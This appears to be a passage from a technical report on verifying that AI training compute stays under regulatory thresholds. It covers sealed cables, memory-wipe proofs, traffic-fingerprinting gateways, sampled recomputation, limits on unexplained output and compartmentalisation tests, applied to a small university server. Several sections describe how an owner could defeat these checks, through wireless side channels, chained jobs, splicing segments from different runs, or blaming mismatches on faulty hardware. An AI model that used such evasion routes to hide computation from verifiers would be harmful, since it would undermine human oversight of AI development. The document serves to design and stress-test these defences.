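A university could probably manage with much less. On a first visit, an inspector would record the serial numbers of the eight chips, seal the unused network ports and fit the one remaining cable with a limiter that also counts the data passing through it. On the next visit, the inspector would read the count and check the seals and serial numbers. If these were unchanged, the group had probably not rewired its server. If a seal was broken, the group would lose its proof for the time since the last visit. Even a full year without proof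 would leave at most 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP unexplained, or 2.5% of the European threshold, so yearly visits might be enough for a single group.

Manufacturers could reduce the need for visits by building the restriction into the chips, so that each chip in a fixed set could exchange data at high speed only with the other chips it was sold with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes verifiable cluster configuration among the uses of such hardware. But as with the secure enclosure for compute counters, the restriction would be only as strong as the chip's defences against tampering by its owner.

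Data could also leave a cluster without using a network cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that an owner might smuggle data out this way even if the verifier monitors every optical fibre leaving the cluster. The effect depends on the hidden route's speed. If the limit is 1 megabyte per second, a route carrying a kilobyte per second adds only 0.1%, but a concealed wireless link at 100 megabytes per second would carry 100 times the limit, making the limit useless.

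## Erased memory and sampled recomputation

Link limits slow the exchange between pods, but a pod can still keep a partly trained model in memory and improve it a little every day for months. Each training step starts from the weights and optimiser state from the previous step, so a run makes progress only if that state is kept between steps. A verifier could try to stop work from building up into a large run by ensuring that no data stays on the chips for long and that everything leaving them came from a small, self-contained calculation.

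This requires a way to confirm that a machine's memory is empty and to check what crosses its network cable. Existing designs are mainly for data centres that only run inference, so a small laboratory that trains its own models would need an adapted version.

### Proving that memory is empty

An inspector can't confirm that a machine is empty by looking through its files, because its software could hide some of them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a proof of secure erasure, in which the owner fills the memory with data the verifier chose. If nobody can compress the data and the machine can return any part of it on demand, the memory has no room for anything else.

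The verifier could send random data over the network, but Amodo estimates that a rack needs 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours on a 400-gigabit link. Amodo prefers to have the machine generate the data from a short seed, using a method by Bursuc and colleagues. An owner might then keep only the seed and compute each answer when the verifier asks for it, so the method makes every entry slow to recompute.

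Each location n in memory receives a label L(n), which depends on the labels of certain other locations, its parents p_1 to p_k:

L(n) = H(n ∥ L(p_1) ∥ … ∥ L(p_k))

H is a hash function and ∥ means joining end to end. The parents' labels depend on their own parents in turn, so an owner who discards a label has to repeat a long series of hashes to recover it. The check has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the seed, and the machine calculates the labels and fills its memory with them.
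2. The verifier asks for the labels at random locations. It has calculated these labels itself, so it doesn't have to store the whole contents.
3. The machine must answer within a time limit that is long enough to read a stored label but too short to recalculate one.

Amodo writes the condition for security as q < γ, where q is the number of hashes a cheater can compute within the time limit and γ is the smallest number needed to recover a label. Some labels are quick to recalculate, so the machine uses them only as intermediate results and fills its memory with the others. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) takes 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes, but because of the intermediate results, the machine has to calculate about 2,000 times as many. At the 40.9 million hashes per second that Amodo measured, this would take more than 61 hours.

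Amodo shortens the process by dividing the memory into chunks, each with a smaller set of labels that is just hard enough to recalculate. A cheater could compute 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond time limit, so Amodo sets γ for ordinary memory at 65,536, the next power of two.

The verifier has to wipe all connected memory at the same time, because data could otherwise move from unwiped memory to memory already wiped. It must also know which machine is answering. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* notes that fetching data from a neighbouring server takes only one or two microseconds, far less than Amodo's limit. A verifier could measure such small differences with a probe near the machine, but the working paper reports that there is no known demonstration of separating one server's memory from another's in this way. For the university group's single server,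 an inspector could unplug the network cable during the wipe.

### What the wipe tests measured

Amodo first erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and all of an attached solid-state disk. It then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to a compute tray of the newer GB200 system. It estimates that wiping the tray, without disks, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

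Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks could therefore need more than 24 hours to fill them, although writing to several disks in parallel might shorten this.

Amodo Design did not wipe a rack, and both GB200 times are extrapolations. One commentator understood the results to mean that wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, which is more than Amodo's write-up supports. Amodo expects less than one gibibyte to remain unwiped if the machine runs a minimal version of Linux, but the 43-minute version of the wipe leaves everything on the disks. Amodo also corrected its first analysis, which had omitted part of the security requirement. It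 has not yet calculated how long the verifier's questions would take or found a way to wipe the memory in network switches.

Several ideas might make wipes faster, but none has published tests. Data centres could keep disks outside the racks and reload approved models from them after each wipe, so that only the 43 minutes would remain. Cutting the power would clear most working memory sooner, but some contents can persist briefly. A verifier could also send random data over the data centre's fast internal network. At 4 terabytes per second, 500 terabytes would take about two minutes, but that network would have to stay unavailable for training.

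### How much gets through between wipes

A wipe destroys only what the owner hasn't already sent elsewhere. If B is the link's speed limit and t_w the time between wipes, then:

saved data ≤ B · t_w

At 10 megabytes per second, a pod can send out 864 gigabytes in a day. That is more than the 640 gigabytes of fast memory on eight H100s, and most of a full update for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Wiping the memory daily would therefore not stop an owner from saving the pod's work.

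Continuing the work is harder, because the pod also has to load the saved state back. If the same limit applies in both directions, loading and saving S bytes takes 2S/B. A state of 432 gigabytes would take the entire day, leaving no time for training. The owner could send compressed updates, as some training methods that rarely exchange data do. With the compression reported for Covenant-72B, an update for a trillion weights would shrink to about 27 gigabytes. But after a wipe, the pod has only the approved model, so it would need all the changes made since then, which grow as training continues.

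More frequent wipes reduce the amount that gets through but cost more working time. The last column assumes that each wipe takes 43 minutes.

| Time between wipes | Data out at 10 MB per second | Data out at 1 MB per second | Time lost to wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 864 GB | 86 GB | 3% |
| 6 hours | 216 GB | 22 GB | 12% |
| 2 hours | 72 GB | 7 GB | 36% |

The strictest settings would also stop the university group. Its 3-billion-weight model has 36 gigabytes of training state. Saving and reloading this at 1 megabyte per second would take 20 hours, so daily wipes would leave only four hours for everything else.

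It would make more sense to wipe the group's server before and after each run. Eight H100s working at full speed for three days can perform about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the server started empty and no trained weights came in during those days, no model on it can have had more training than that amount. The verifier wouldn't need any count from the chip, but it would need to know what came in over the cable and what went out before the final wipe.

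### Recording traffic without reading it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway sits behind the point where the owner removes the encryption used on the internet, so it usually handles readable prompts, answers and files. The verifier receives only their hashes, and the owner stores the originals in case the verifier later asks about them.

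The gateway also has to stop the owner from hiding messages in parts of the traffic that a later replay can't check. A data packet moves through it as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites optional fields in the packet's header, such as port numbers, with random values.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.

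If one side controlled the random values, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore chooses its numbers in secret and commits to them before revealing them, and the gateway combines both sets.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can check what the other's processors send. An optical splitter copies the light in a fibre, so the owner receives everything that goes to the verifier. The owner calculates the same hashes from its own records and confirms that the verifier's equipment sent nothing else. The owner's equipment retimes the hashes on their way out, and the verifier uses another splitter to confirm that they arrive unchanged. The simplest splitters are two strands of glass fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

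Taps at the edge of a data centre are also cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that they would add less than 0.01% to its cost, while optical taps on its internal links would add 0.2% to 1.5%. Tapping the internal links would reveal more, because links to the storage system carry datasets and saved models, and links between chips carry gradients. But a tap on the links between racks misses traffic inside each rack, and much of that traffic travels as electrical signals over copper, which an optical splitter can't copy. Cankaya expects that copper taps would require help from component makers and take at least a year to reach production.

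For the university group, one tap on the server's outside cable would be enough, because the entire run happens inside the server. But the cost estimate for large sites doesn't apply here. Eight H100s at $30,000 each cost $240,000, and 0.01% of that is $24, which wouldn't pay for the fibre and fittings. The group would also have to store everything that crossed the cable for as long as the rules required.

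The gateway is still a design. Its developers have run a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Choosing and recomputing random pieces

Hashes show that the owner hasn't altered its records, but not what the chips were computing. The verifier finds out by choosing some of the hashes at random and asking the owner to explain them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work inside a sealed room in the owner's data centre:

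1. The verifier sends its choice over a one-way link.
2. The owner supplies the matching traffic, a list of what each part of it was, and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
3. At least three small computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and reassemble the files.
4. Each has the calculation repeated and compares the result with the traffic that the gateway recorded.
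5. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

Scher and Thiergart called the mutually trusted computers needed for partial replay "a tall order". The working paper relies on mutual checking instead of mutual trust. Even the fast chips that repeat the calculation can be ordinary ones that neither side trusts. These chips receive the inputs but not the claimed output, so a manipulated chip can't simply return the answer that the owner needs.

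An owner that can't supply traffic matching a hash has failed the check. But if the calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties would have to investigate. The working paper warns that owners could blame every discrepancy on faulty equipment, and that a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. It recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how to handle such cases.

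As with sampled replays of whole runs, random checks limit how many records can be false. If the verifier recomputes 0.1% of them, an owner with 3,000 false records has a 5% chance of escaping detection. How much those 3,000 records matter depends on their size. Short chatbot answers would add up to very little, but 3,000 gradients, each for a trillion weights, would be enough for a substantial part of a training run.

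A verifier may want to recompute only a few segments of a long job. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might then present segments of different training runs as consecutive parts of one. Their possible safeguards include random starting weights, a random data order, and checks that the results appeared at the right time and in the right order. It is still unclear which of these would be enough. The verifier can avoid this problem with a small run by recomputing all of it.

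### Limiting the output that nobody can explain

Undeclared work can still take place behind a gateway at the edge, but it is of little use if the owner can't get the results out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* bases a verification system on this. The system isolates the owner's machines behind a device that records commitments to their encrypted traffic. From time to time, the verifier picks an output at random and asks the owner to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

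Information theory gives a measure of "well". If the permitted calculation gives an output y the probability p(y), the part left unexplained is:

unexplained information = −log₂ p(y) bits

The better a replay predicts a model's output, the less room there is for a hidden message, and an output it predicts with certainty leaves no room at all. If the replay gives a token a probability of 93%, about 0.1 bits remain unexplained. Without the replay, each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could convey up to 17 bits.

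The proposal offers three ways to do the recomputation without exposing the owner's secrets. The owner could do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside one the owner controls, or the owner could supply a zero-knowledge proof. A prototype is still being planned.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how much data could leak through ordinary model outputs, using a figure of about 0.1 bits per token for replays that don't reproduce the calculation exactly. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would be 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Staged hardware failures could leak about one kilobit a day at the normal rate of breakdowns. Exactly repeatable arithmetic would remove most of the leak through outputs.

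The same estimate is reassuring for small users. Eight chips at the same rate would leak about 17 megabytes a day, or half a gigabyte a month. At that speed, sending one compressed 27-gigabyte update for a trillion weights would take more than four years. As with the other limits, a regulator would have to set the allowance for all exempt servers together.

All of these figures are based on the assumptions that data can leave only through the gateway and that incoming data is unrestricted, because users can send a model whatever they like.

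### Compartmentalised workloads

Recomputing an output shows that the declared program produced it, but that program might be training a model. A verifier who can read the code may be able to tell, but owners won't want to show their code and could make it hard to understand. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a test that works without showing the verifier any code or weights. The test relies on a property that, according to the paper, inference naturally has and frontier training can't have.

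A workload is compartmentalised if its traffic divides into pairs, each with an input x_i and an output y_i, so that one fixed program P links every pair within set limits:

y_i = P(x_i), size(x_i) ≤ I, size(y_i) ≤ O, compute(x_i → y_i) ≤ C

I and O are limits in bytes, and C is a limit in FLOP. P contains the model's weights and the code that runs it. The owner commits to P in advance and can't change it during the work. Each output must be computed only from its own input and P, so a calculation can't use information from an earlier one.

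A check could use taps that record the traffic between racks as hashes. The owner divides the traffic into input-output pairs, and the verifier picks pairs at random. A replay machine that contains only P receives each input and must reproduce the output. The verifier compares hashes and measures how much data went in and how long the machine took, which puts an upper limit on the compute it could have used. The machine can belong to the owner, so the secrets stay with the owner. But it would have to start without any other stored data, which is another use for memory wipes.

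Ordinary inference passes easily. One of the paper's authors gives the example of a million-token request, which takes up about 2 megabytes. Those 2 megabytes, the frozen program and a small amount of compute are enough to reproduce the answer.

Suppose the owner wants to train a model on a trillion tokens and presents the whole run as one pair, with the training text as the input and the finished weights as the output. The text is a million times larger than the request and takes roughly a million times as much compute to process, so the pair would exceed both I and C by a factor of about a million. This example is conservative, because developers now train leading models on 30 to 100 times as much text.

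The owner could also present every training step as a separate pair, with no more tokens than a normal request. The compute would then be acceptable, but each step needs the weights and optimiser state from the step before. These aren't part of P, which the owner froze before the run started, so they would have to be part of the input. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large open model, they come to between 10 and 20 terabytes:

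10 TB / 2 MB = 5 million
20 TB / 2 MB = 10 million

Each step would therefore exceed the input limit by a factor of 5 to 10 million. Dividing the state into small packages wouldn't help by itself, since each output can depend on only one package.

Various techniques can compress the state or reduce how often machines exchange it, but even the compressed update of 27 gigabytes is more than 13,000 times the size of the request. The paper claims that no data centre could pass its tests while performing a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed for the purpose. This argument is theoretical and deserves the same attempts to break it as any other security claim.

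The argument covers only work on the monitored machines, so it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning in which unmonitored chips update the weights. The frozen program makes this less useful, because the monitored machines would keep using old weights until the owner registered new ones. Limits on incoming data and on how often an owner may register a new program would also help. If commercial models began to change their own weights while serving customers, honest inference would fail the test too.

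If the taps cover only the links between racks, activity inside a rack is also hard to see. A rack could build up a model in its memory without sending anything to its neighbours. Wiping the memory limits how long it can do this, so the two methods work better together.

### Looser bounds for small runs

The university group would also fail under limits this tight, because its 36 gigabytes of training state is 18,000 times the size of the 2-megabyte request. Under compartmentalisation as proposed, a laboratory that only uses finished models would pass, but one that trains its own would not.

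A regulator could instead treat an entire small run as one pair and raise the limits to fit it. The table compares the group's run with inference and training for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per token. Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, and training takes six.

| Work presented as one pair | Input | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a request with a million tokens | 2 MB | 2 × 10^18 FLOP |
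| The group's whole run (3 billion weights, 55 billion tokens) | 110 GB | 10^21 FLOP |
| One training step of the large model on a million tokens | 10–20 TB | 6 × 10^18 FLOP |
| The large model's whole run on a trillion tokens | 2 TB | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |

Limits of 110 gigabytes and 10^21 FLOP would allow the group's run and still exclude both ways of presenting the large one. But a step of the large model would exceed the new input limit by a factor of only 90 to 180, compared with millions before, and better compression might close a gap that size.

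Chained jobs are the more immediate problem, because a 110-gigabyte input could contain the weights from an earlier job. At 10^21 FLOP per job, a chain would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 10,000 jobs.

The output limit helps here because it caps how much each job can pass on. If every job in a chain produced at most 6 gigabytes, the size of the group's finished weights, the chain could train a model with about 3 billion weights at two bytes each. To use 10^25 FLOP on such a model, the owner would have to train it on about 560 trillion tokens, nearly 20 times the 30 trillion reported for Llama 4 Behemoth.

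More generally, suppose that the whole model has to fit within the output limit O and that the owner has D tokens of useful text. By the European Commission's second method, the most compute a chain can sensibly use is:

6 × (O/2) × D = 3 · O · D

With 30 trillion tokens and an output limit of 6 gigabytes, this is 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A chain would need a limit of about 110 gigabytes to reach 10^25. So it seems a limit could allow many small runs while making long chains a poor way to train a model.

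This calculation extends the published idea well beyond inference, and it has weak points. An owner could reuse the same text many times, or divide a larger model among several jobs. Limits on the number of jobs and on link speed would slow this down but not prevent it. A chain of jobs that wastes compute also breaks a rule that counts FLOP. An output limit can therefore discourage chained jobs, but it doesn't prove that a run stayed below H.

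To rule out chains, the verifier has to know what the input is. It could accept text, a random seed and models from the register, but no other weights. But if it sees only sizes and hashes, it can't tell 110 gigabytes of weights from 110 gigabytes of text. Checking the input would again take a replay on a trusted cluster or a zero-knowledge proof. The looser version therefore loses the main advantage of compartmentalisation, which is that the verifier needs to know only sizes, compute and matching hashes.

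Fine-tuning could fit within the input and output limits. After a wipe, the laboratory could load a registered model through a server that the verifier trusts, so the model's 2 terabytes wouldn't count towards the input limit. A low output limit would let an adapter through, because it is small, but block a full set of new weights.

Wipes and taps may be more useful for the time between declared runs, which replay does not explain. The gateway's record would show whether anything left the university group's server besides the 6 gigabytes of weights from its declared run. If nothing else did, and the memory was empty at the end of the month, then no results survived from any hidden work on those chips. The group could prove this without accounting for every idle hour.

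That conclusion depends on the seals, the cable and the wipe, and it does not address small leaks or ordinary inference done for someone else's training run. It could still be tested with very little equipment. The gateway's developers say a first demonstration could consist of one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. A small laboratory's entire installation would be about that size, so the same equipment could run a declared training job, and a second team could then spend a month trying to carry an undeclared one past the wipes.
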